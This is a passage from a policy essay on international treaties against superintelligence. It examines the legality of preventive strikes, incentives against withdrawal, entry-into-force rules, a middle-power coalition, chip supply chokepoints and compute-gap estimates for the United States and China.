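Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. It has the same problem as the 1946 plan, because training a model, like building a bomb, is not obviously an armed attack. The draft argues that self-defence must sometimes come early because waiting for an attack could be fatal. Most lawyers who accept early self-defence at all require an imminent attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make bombs, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

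Governments have become more tolerant of such strikes. The Arms Control Association calls the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear programme illegal, and an essay published by SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, criticises European leaders for apparently accepting violations of international law. Their silence does not change the Charter, which prevails over any other treaty its members sign.

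One could argue that the parties consented in advance to strikes on their own territory. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each a right to "take action" in Cyprus if its constitutional order broke down, with the sole aim of restoring that order. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. Article XII forbids occupation, but the Cyprus treaty also limited the purpose of any action, and that did not prevent this outcome.

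MIRI's low compute threshold makes the legal case harder, because the draft treats any unauthorised training run above it as an attempt at superintelligence. According to the draft, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. A new run of that size might be dangerous if algorithms had improved greatly, but few judges would call it an imminent attack.

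The risk of war is more serious than the legal objection. The attacker decides whether its own evidence is credible, and governments get this wrong. In 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Khartoum that it had linked to nerve gas, largely on the basis of one soil sample. It never produced convincing proof. A nuclear-armed government that saw missiles heading for a military data centre could not be sure that the attack would end there, whatever the published statement said. The target is also least likely to keep its promise not to retaliate when it thinks the accusation is false.

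A drafter could keep each party's right to impose sanctions or stop supplies on its own evidence, but require a finding from an outside council before anyone used force. Neither the attacker nor the target should vote on that finding, so the council would need several other members. States might still strike without the finding, but they would be violating the treaty and could not cite it as justification.

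### Making it expensive to leave

Scher and colleagues mention gentler ways to discourage withdrawal, which they left out of their draft to keep it simple. Each leading power could hold an off-switch for the other's clusters, other parties could stop renewing a withdrawing state's chip licences, or important data centres could be located in third countries. No state has given a rival an off-switch for its main computers, so there is no precedent for judging that option. States have more experience with arrangements involving money, property abroad and supplies.

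The best precedent for a deposit comes from the 1981 settlement that freed 52 American hostages in Iran. Iran placed $1 billion in an account in the Netherlands to pay American claims that a tribunal upheld, and had to top it up whenever it fell below $500 million. Americans collected more than $2 billion without having to ask Iran for each payment, but Iran stopped topping up the account in 1992. The European Union's 1997 deficit rules required a deposit only after a breach, and the EU never collected one. An AI treaty should therefore require each state to pay the whole deposit when it joins.

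The deposit would have to be enormous. A government that saw a 10 per cent chance of gaining $10 trillion by leaving would be deterred only if it stood to lose at least $1 trillion. The United States would also have to pay in something other than dollars, which it can create. A deposit might persuade a middle-sized state to keep its commitments, but it would matter little to a leading power that expected superintelligence to make it supreme.

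Property held on other parties' territory has a mixed record as leverage. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, most of it in Belgium, and Russia kept fighting. Such assets are more useful in bargaining. Releasing Iran's frozen money helped to free the hostages in 1981, and Xinhua reports that Iran wants frozen money released again as part of ending the 2026 war. Chips kept abroad would be a better pledge than money, because a country that left the treaty would lose computing power and the other parties would gain it. But the host country could also seize chips from an owner that had kept to the treaty. After the 2022 sanctions, Russia kept about 400 airliners leased from foreign companies that had done nothing to it.

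The threat of losing supplies has the best evidence behind it, even against the United States. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that American carmakers, chip companies and arms manufacturers need. Three weeks later Trump and Xi struck a deal in which China postponed the controls for a year, while the United States cut tariffs and suspended a new rule against subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. The Security Council has encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve a right to take back material and equipment if the buyer leaves its inspection agreement. Contracts for chips and chipmaking machines could include the same right, though nobody could take the hardware back from an unwilling superpower.

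A cut in supplies takes time to have an effect, which favours MIRI's 12-month notice period over Finke's four-month one, provided that suppliers can stop deliveries on the day notice arrives. A leading developer could get through four months on the chips it had in stock, but after a year without new chips, parts or repairs, it would be falling behind.

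## Bringing the treaty into force when the United States or China stays out

A leading power can avoid a treaty's inspectors and penalties by never joining. Whether other states can go ahead without that power depends first on the rule for entry into force, which sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify a treaty before it binds anyone.

### Who can stop a treaty from starting

The 1996 nuclear test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The negotiators listed every state that had taken part in the talks and had a nuclear reactor, because they wanted to include any state that might build a bomb. Thirty years later, more than 170 states have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force because nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Other weapons treaties needed only a set number of ratifications,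 from any states.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | In force since | Results without the absent powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | All 44 named states | Not in force | More than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean tests, but no right to inspect a test site |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 | 1997 | Hardly tested, since the United States and China joined four days before it took effect and Russia six months after |
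| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Any 40 | 1999 | Parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, China and Russia never joined |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Any 50 | 2021 | No nuclear-armed state has joined or given up a weapon |

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can put pressure on a superpower by taking effect after a set number of ratifications. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, which started a 180-day countdown that the US Senate could not stop. The deadline worked because Americans wanted things that only members could have. If the United States had still been outside on 29 April 1997, it would have had no seat on the executive council, and its chemical companies would gradually have lost customers in member states. The industry put the possible loss at up to $600 million a year. The Senate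 approved the treaty on 24 April.

The Mine Ban Treaty had some influence on the United States even though it never joined. It largely stopped using anti-personnel mines, though it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But armies can fight without these mines, and Russia's absence still damaged the treaty. In 2025 five of Russia's European neighbours gave notice that they were leaving because they feared a Russian attack. A government that thinks superintelligence will decide who rules the world will probably treat it more like nuclear weapons than like mines, and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has had no effect on the nuclear powers.

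A treaty's entry into force can also depend on its members' share of something, such as emissions, instead of their number. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 states, including developed countries with 55 per cent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States, with 36 per cent, rejected it in 2001, the others had 64 per cent. Russia accounted for 17 percentage points of that, so it could block the protocol alone, and it ratified only after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. If an AI treaty required members to have 55 per cent of the world's AI computing power, the United States could block it by not joining.

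Latin American governments found a compromise in their 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region. It required ratifications from every state in the region and several outside powers before it took effect, but any state could waive that condition for itself. By 1969 eleven had done so, and the treaty was in force among them. Argentina and Brazil joined them fully in 1994. A similar waiver would let cautious states wait for the United States and China to join without holding back states that were willing to start.

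### Why states join or stay out

In the 1990s, the economist Scott Barrett studied the conditions under which a treaty can sustain itself without a world government to enforce it. He reasoned that no party can stand to gain by leaving, and no outsider by joining. He found that treaties meeting these conditions tend to have few members or achieve little.

A simple example with ten equal states shows why. Each state that restrains itself loses 3.5 points but makes all ten, including those outside the treaty, safer by 1 point each. If all ten join, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 points. But a state that leaves gets 9 points from the others' restraint and loses nothing, so every member is tempted to leave. Departures stop when four members remain. Each of them gets only half a point, but if one more left, the other three would each lose 3.5 points for a benefit of 3, so they would leave too. The six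 outsiders get 4 points each, much more than the members.

Now suppose that trade in AI goods between any two states is worth 1 point to each, and that members refuse such trade with outsiders. Staying out then always yields a net gain of zero, because an outsider loses one point of trade for each point of safety it gains.

| Other states already in | Stay out, no trade limits | Join, no trade limits | Stay out, trade limits | Join, trade limits |
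|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | −5.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 |

If the treaty limits members' trade with non-members, a state gains by joining once six others are in, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. With fewer than seven members, those inside want to leave, because they have cut themselves off from most of the market. The treaty should therefore take effect only when seven states have ratified it, so that the first to ratify give up nothing while they wait for the others.

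William Nordhaus, another economist, reached a similar result for climate policy in 2015. In his model, no substantial climate agreement was stable without penalties, but small tariffs on imports from non-members could sustain a large club of countries that cut emissions deeply.

The example makes an AI treaty look too effective, though, because it gives every state equal weight and assumes that safety grows steadily with membership. MIRI points out that a single reckless project outside the treaty could undo the restraint of every state inside it. If nine of the ten states join but the United States stays out, the nine may be hardly safer than before, and their treaty would be useful mainly as a way to bring the United States in.

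How hard that would be depends on what the Americans want. In the example, each state would most like the others to hold back while it carries on. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) instead treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which both powers would prefer that nobody raced and each races only for fear that the other will. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would risk war between the great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy, so even the winner could end up worse off. If they are right, reassuring a leading power that its rival will hold back matters more than threatening to punish it, but reassurance won't help if its leaders think they can win safely.

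### How the Montreal Protocol used trade

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for trade limits. It took effect in 1989, after ratification by at least 11 states accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals. Its parties then banned imports of those chemicals from non-parties, later stopped exports to them, and restricted goods such as refrigerators that contained the chemicals. A country that stayed out could keep making the chemicals but had fewer and fewer places to sell them, and eventually every state joined.

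The trade restrictions were only part of the reason. From 1990 rich members also paid poorer ones to change over, and China and India joined within two years. Substitutes were becoming available too. Above all, the United States, a leading producer, had pushed for the treaty and belonged to it from the start, so the restrictions never had to bring in the strongest state. The restrictions are therefore good evidence that a large coalition can bring in the remaining states, but much weaker evidence that a coalition of medium-sized states can bring in a superpower.

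The protocol let parties trade freely with a non-party that proved it was following the rules, an exemption that would be particularly useful in an AI treaty. An American president might want to obey the treaty but lack the consent of two thirds of the Senate needed to join it. If the president opened American data centres to inspectors and kept training below the limits, the parties could keep selling chipmaking machines to the United States. The exemption should end as soon as inspectors lose access, since a later president could reverse the policy in a day.

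### The agreement among middle powers

The middle-power draft of late 2025 is designed to take effect without the United States or China. It argues that countries like Germany, Japan and Brazil are in a dangerous position because they can't win a race to superintelligence or stop it alone. By default, it says, they will attach themselves to one of the two leaders and hope that it respects their independence after winning, a hope that fails if the winner loses control of its AI.

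The agreement would enter into force once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. The drafters chose a threshold high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without one. Before the agreement took effect, signatories would not have to punish anyone, so they could show one another that they were serious without provoking Washington or Beijing while the group was still weak.

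Members would submit to a system for verifying that nobody is building superintelligence, such as the one in Articles IV to IX of MIRI's draft. They would also control exports of AI hardware and software, and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. A country that did increasingly dangerous AI research outside the verification system would meet rising penalties:

1. Stricter export controls
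2. Sanctions on particular people or organisations
3. Broad trade embargoes
4. Complete economic isolation

The agreement would tie each penalty to a red line announced beforehand, so the leading powers would know what to expect. All members would impose the penalty together. To retaliate, the United States would have to act against the whole group.

For extreme cases, the members would declare the most dangerous research an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and so claim a right of self-defence against it. Like MIRI's Article XII, this relies on a very broad reading of the UN Charter, and a coalition without the United States or China would have far less military power to back its threat. The drafters defend the clause by arguing that two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, whereas a country that automated all of AI research might pull further ahead every month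 until nobody could resist it.

### Reaching 20 per cent

The two conditions can be checked against 2025 estimates, using the IMF's for GDP at market exchange rates and the UN's for population. A fifth of the world economy was about $23 trillion, and a fifth of the world's population was about 1.65 billion people.

| Possible members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
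| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same group and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The first group with Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Bangladesh | 34% | 20% | Barely |
| EU and India alone | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 7% | 30% | No |

For the rich democracies that seem most likely to start such a coalition, the population condition is much harder to meet than the GDP condition. They have one and a half times the GDP they need but less than half the population. Measuring GDP by purchasing power would reduce their share to about 23 per cent, which is still enough. For a coalition of large developing countries, the GDP condition is the obstacle.

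India could solve the population problem alone, which gives it a strong bargaining position. Its position is weaker than Russia's was over Kyoto, because four other large countries could take its place. India has refused to join either the NPT or the test ban treaty, partly because it thought they favoured the existing nuclear powers. A treaty aimed at the two leading AI powers might appeal to it more, but India also wants to build up its own AI industry and would have to accept the same limits.

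The population condition makes the coalition more representative, but neither it nor the GDP condition measures leverage over the leading powers. India, Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Spain, Canada and Brazil would meet both conditions, with 22 per cent of the world's GDP and 25 per cent of its population. The treaty could then take effect without the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, which together supply most of what the leading powers can't easily replace. Requiring any two of these four to join would be better than requiring all four, which would repeat the test ban's mistake of letting each required country block the treaty.

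### What the suppliers control

Chatham House suggests that middle powers can gain influence by making themselves indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain, as a few already have.

| Supply | Main suppliers outside the two powers | Ties to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | ASML in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany | ASML makes the light source in San Diego. Both countries rely on NATO |
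| Manufacture of leading AI chips | TSMC in Taiwan | Taiwan needs American arms against China. North American customers provided about 70 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | American troops help defend the country, and the American firm Micron also makes this memory |
| Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits | Several Japanese firms, with around nine tenths of the advanced kind | American troops and nuclear protection |

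Halting supplies from TSMC would hurt the United States fastest, because it would cut off finished chips. Halting supplies from ASML would hurt more slowly, because factories could keep using the machines they had until they needed parts. All four suppliers depend on Washington for their defence, and Taiwan, which could do the most immediate damage, depends on it most. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not sign an ordinary treaty. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory, and an AI treaty could admit it on a similar basis, though China would probably object to anything that looked like recognition.

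The United States also depends on the middle powers. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that the United States must rally its partners to keep chipmaking equipment from China. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay published by Forethought, argues that because it is unclear which of the two powers would reach superintelligence first, middle powers should help the United States and use its need for them as leverage. They could threaten to withhold chips or to turn to China. The essay would have them bargain over an American victory, whereas the middle-power draft would try to prevent anyone from winning. A government could try bargaining first and keep the draft treaty in reserve, but it would have to decide before the United States had enough factories of its own to no longer need its help.

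Using a chokepoint also encourages others to get around it. In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports of photoresist and two other chemicals to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. South Korean chip factories never had to stop. They found other suppliers, and the government paid for domestic production. Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than these chemicals, but a coalition could probably use its leverage effectively only once, so it should not do so over a minor breach.

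### Washington's own coalition

Most of these suppliers already belong to Pax Silica, a coalition led by the United States. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. By June 2026 its members included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Britain and India, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The EU has also joined, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and notes criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

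On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The signatories agreed on a common way to identify the technologies and infrastructure that AI depends on, from manufacturing know-how to ports, and called for stronger enforcement of the national rules that protect them. They also proposed five working groups, including ones on supply chains and security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026) reported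 that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

The United States has gathered most of the states that a middle-power treaty would need. Its nine partners have 15 per cent of the world's GDP and 21 per cent of its population. Adding Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would raise those shares to 21 and 23 per cent, enough to bring the middle-power agreement into force. The working groups could also give them a shared list of sensitive technologies and officials who are used to coordinating controls, both of which a joint embargo would require.

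The partners, however, signed to keep the technology from hostile states and to build AI faster. In June Helberg said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". The State Department had also prepared a letter telling 35 governments that they must choose between the American coalition and China's, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). A government that gets such a letter for talking to Beijing would probably expect a harsher response if it stopped selling to America. China objects too, and the official Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain.

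### Could the coalition withstand the pressure?

The United States could break up the coalition by offering one member a trade deal and threatening another with tariffs, much as it pressed individual states before the vote on the shipping charge. China could do the same to countries that sell it minerals or food. The first version of the middle-power agreement does not deal with this, as its drafters accept. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, and say everything depends on leaders who really believe in the danger. A government would be hard to bribe if it expected even a good outcome to leave it a province of an American empire.

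That is true of a convinced government, but elections replace governments, and a heavy penalty for leaving would also deter states from joining. Compensation seems more promising. If the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia each paid 0.1 per cent of GDP into a common fund, they would raise about $35 billion a year, close to ASML's worldwide sales in 2025. Customers in the United States and China made up about half of ASML's sales in 2024, so the fund could cover the loss of their business with plenty left over. It could not replace American protection against Russia or North Korea, so a coalition that wanted Poland or South Korea to stay would also have to address their defence.

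Retaliation could also take the form of restricted access to AI. Seth (2026) reported in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* that the United States briefly limited foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in the summer of 2026. Helberg said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe, but the episode showed that Washington can switch off services that foreign companies rely on. The agreement would have its members restrict those services themselves when they have few good substitutes to offer their own businesses, which is much more than the Montreal Protocol required of its members.

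Import limits would also be difficult to enforce against Chinese models. Many of them are open, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at more than 700 million. A customs service can't block copies that people already have. Import limits could still stop companies from selling services built on new Chinese models, and those sales would bring in most of the money.

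Export controls have already cut China off from ASML's most advanced machines, so a new embargo would take less from China than from the United States, and American officials would call it a gift to Beijing. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts cited by InternetUA think China could lead the world in large language models by 2030. MIRI thinks China is making slow progress in copying each step of chipmaking because the machines are so complex. Both could be right, because software can partly make up for weaker chips. Either way, the coalition has less leverage over China than over the United States, and its leverage over China will probably shrink sooner.

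The agreement's red lines depend on members being able to see what happens in the leading powers' laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that states have strong reasons to watch how close their rivals are to superintelligence, but its title suggests that this is difficult to see. The coalition would have no inspectors in either country, and several likely members get much of their intelligence from the United States. Red lines should therefore be based on things satellites can see, such as a large new data centre.

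Getting a holdout to join becomes harder as superintelligence gets closer. Suppose complete isolation cost the United States a tenth of its output, or about $3 trillion a year. The essay on middle powers describes a scenario in which America produces 99 per cent of world GDP after building superintelligence. A president who believed that could happen within three years might well accept the cost. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Nvidia Case Exposes a Double Standard in U.S. Export Enforcement* (2026), President Trump said in July 2026 that "Whoever wins with AI is going to win", while explaining why Washington had to be careful with safeguards that might let China get ahead.

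The drafters largely agree, writing that even complete isolation may fail once a superpower thinks victory is near. This is why they want the coalition to form early and why they included the claim of self-defence. In reply to a critic, they added that economic measures could at least slow the leading powers' programmes and give middle powers time to take military deterrence seriously. But few middle powers could deter the United States. Britain's nuclear missiles come from a stock it shares with the US Navy, and France's arsenal exists to protect France. The agreement's economic measures are useful only while leaders still think superintelligence is uncertain or some years away, and its military measures don't make up for their loss after that.

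### One power absent, or both

MIRI argues that a treaty against superintelligence can work without every country. A coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could stop a holdout from training a dangerous model. The holdout's existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. Members would ban imports of its AI services and offer countries that joined the use of supervised computing clusters. The ban on dangerous research would apply to members' citizens abroad, so a researcher who moved to a laboratory in a country outside the treaty could face arrest. This is meant to prevent a few experts from continuing the research in a country with no rules.

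The argument is convincing for a holdout such as Brazil, and fairly convincing even for Russia. MIRI cites North Korea as an example of how the world punishes a state that rejects a treaty. But North Korea has nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and one superintelligence would defeat the purpose of an AI treaty. MIRI's better evidence is the chip supply chain, which no country has managed to copy.

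But the argument depends on both the United States and China joining. MIRI says that if they and their close allies joined, a country outside the treaty would find it virtually impossible to make the best AI hardware. It expects most other countries with many chips to join because they depend on trade with one of the two. The Existential Risk Observatory, which proposes a treaty to pause AI when national safety institutes find the risk unacceptable, says an effective treaty needs both countries.

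If the United States joined and halted while China stayed out, China would start with about a fifth of America's computing power, on Epoch AI's figures for 2025. If its stock of chips doubled and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, its effective computing power would grow sixfold a year and close the gap in about eleven months. If an embargo left China with no new chips and it lost a fifth of its old ones each year, its effective power would still grow 2.4-fold a year and close the gap in about 22 months. The embargo would gain the coalition less than a year, and China's own factories would shorten that. Better algorithms account for most of the growth in these estimates, so the ban on sharing research could matter as much as the embargo. MIRI likewise says that a halt by the leading country alone is probably not enough. An American government would know this and would be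 unlikely to keep its promise for long, even with most of the world's chips and nearly all the suppliers covered by the treaty.

If China joined and the United States stayed out, the treaty would begin with at most a quarter of the computing power in Epoch AI's catalogue. China could use its control over rare earths to add to the pressure from ASML and TSMC, and America would face serious shortages. But America would still have the world's largest stock of chips, some of the newest factories and many of the best developers, and shortages would take years to erode these advantages. The politics look even worse, because Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to join China in an embargo on the country that defends them, and Taiwan would have to help the government that claims its territory. This is difficult to imagine unless an AI disaster had already turned these countries against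 the American programme.

With both powers outside, the middle-power agreement would control about a tenth of the computing power and face opposition from both. Its members could still pass laws at home, pay for research on verification and prepare an embargo. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* goes further and proposes concentrating most frontier computing in a few secure facilities under shared control. A coalition of middle powers could offer sites and neutral staff for such a project, but at first it would have few chips to install there, so it could not match MIRI's offer of computing power to new members.

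The middle-power agreement relies on rivalry to bring in the United States and China. According to the proposal, once the coalition is large enough, either power could badly weaken the other by joining first, because the other would then face everybody else alone. Each might then hurry to join before its rival did. But the first to join would have to stop its own frontier training and let inspectors in. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the question of whether states would accept that much monitoring at all. If the leading power joined first, it would also be giving up its lead for an embargo that worked slowly, since its rival could keep training on the chips it already had. The offer suits the power that is behind, currently China, but if China accepted, the treaty would look to Washington like a Chinese project.

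A clause on joint accession would reduce this problem. Either power could ratify first, on condition that its limits took effect only once the other had ratified, and both countries would admit inspectors on the same day. Meanwhile, the coalition could suspend its penalties against a power that had ratified on these terms and frozen its largest training runs, so that it was not punished for waiting for its rival. In September 2016 Presidents Obama and Xi handed over their ratifications of the Paris climate agreement together in Hangzhou, which is a precedent for the joint ceremony, at least. To take effect, the agreement needed 55 parties with 55 per cent of the world's emissions. The two countries had about 38 per cent, and the agreement was in force two months later.
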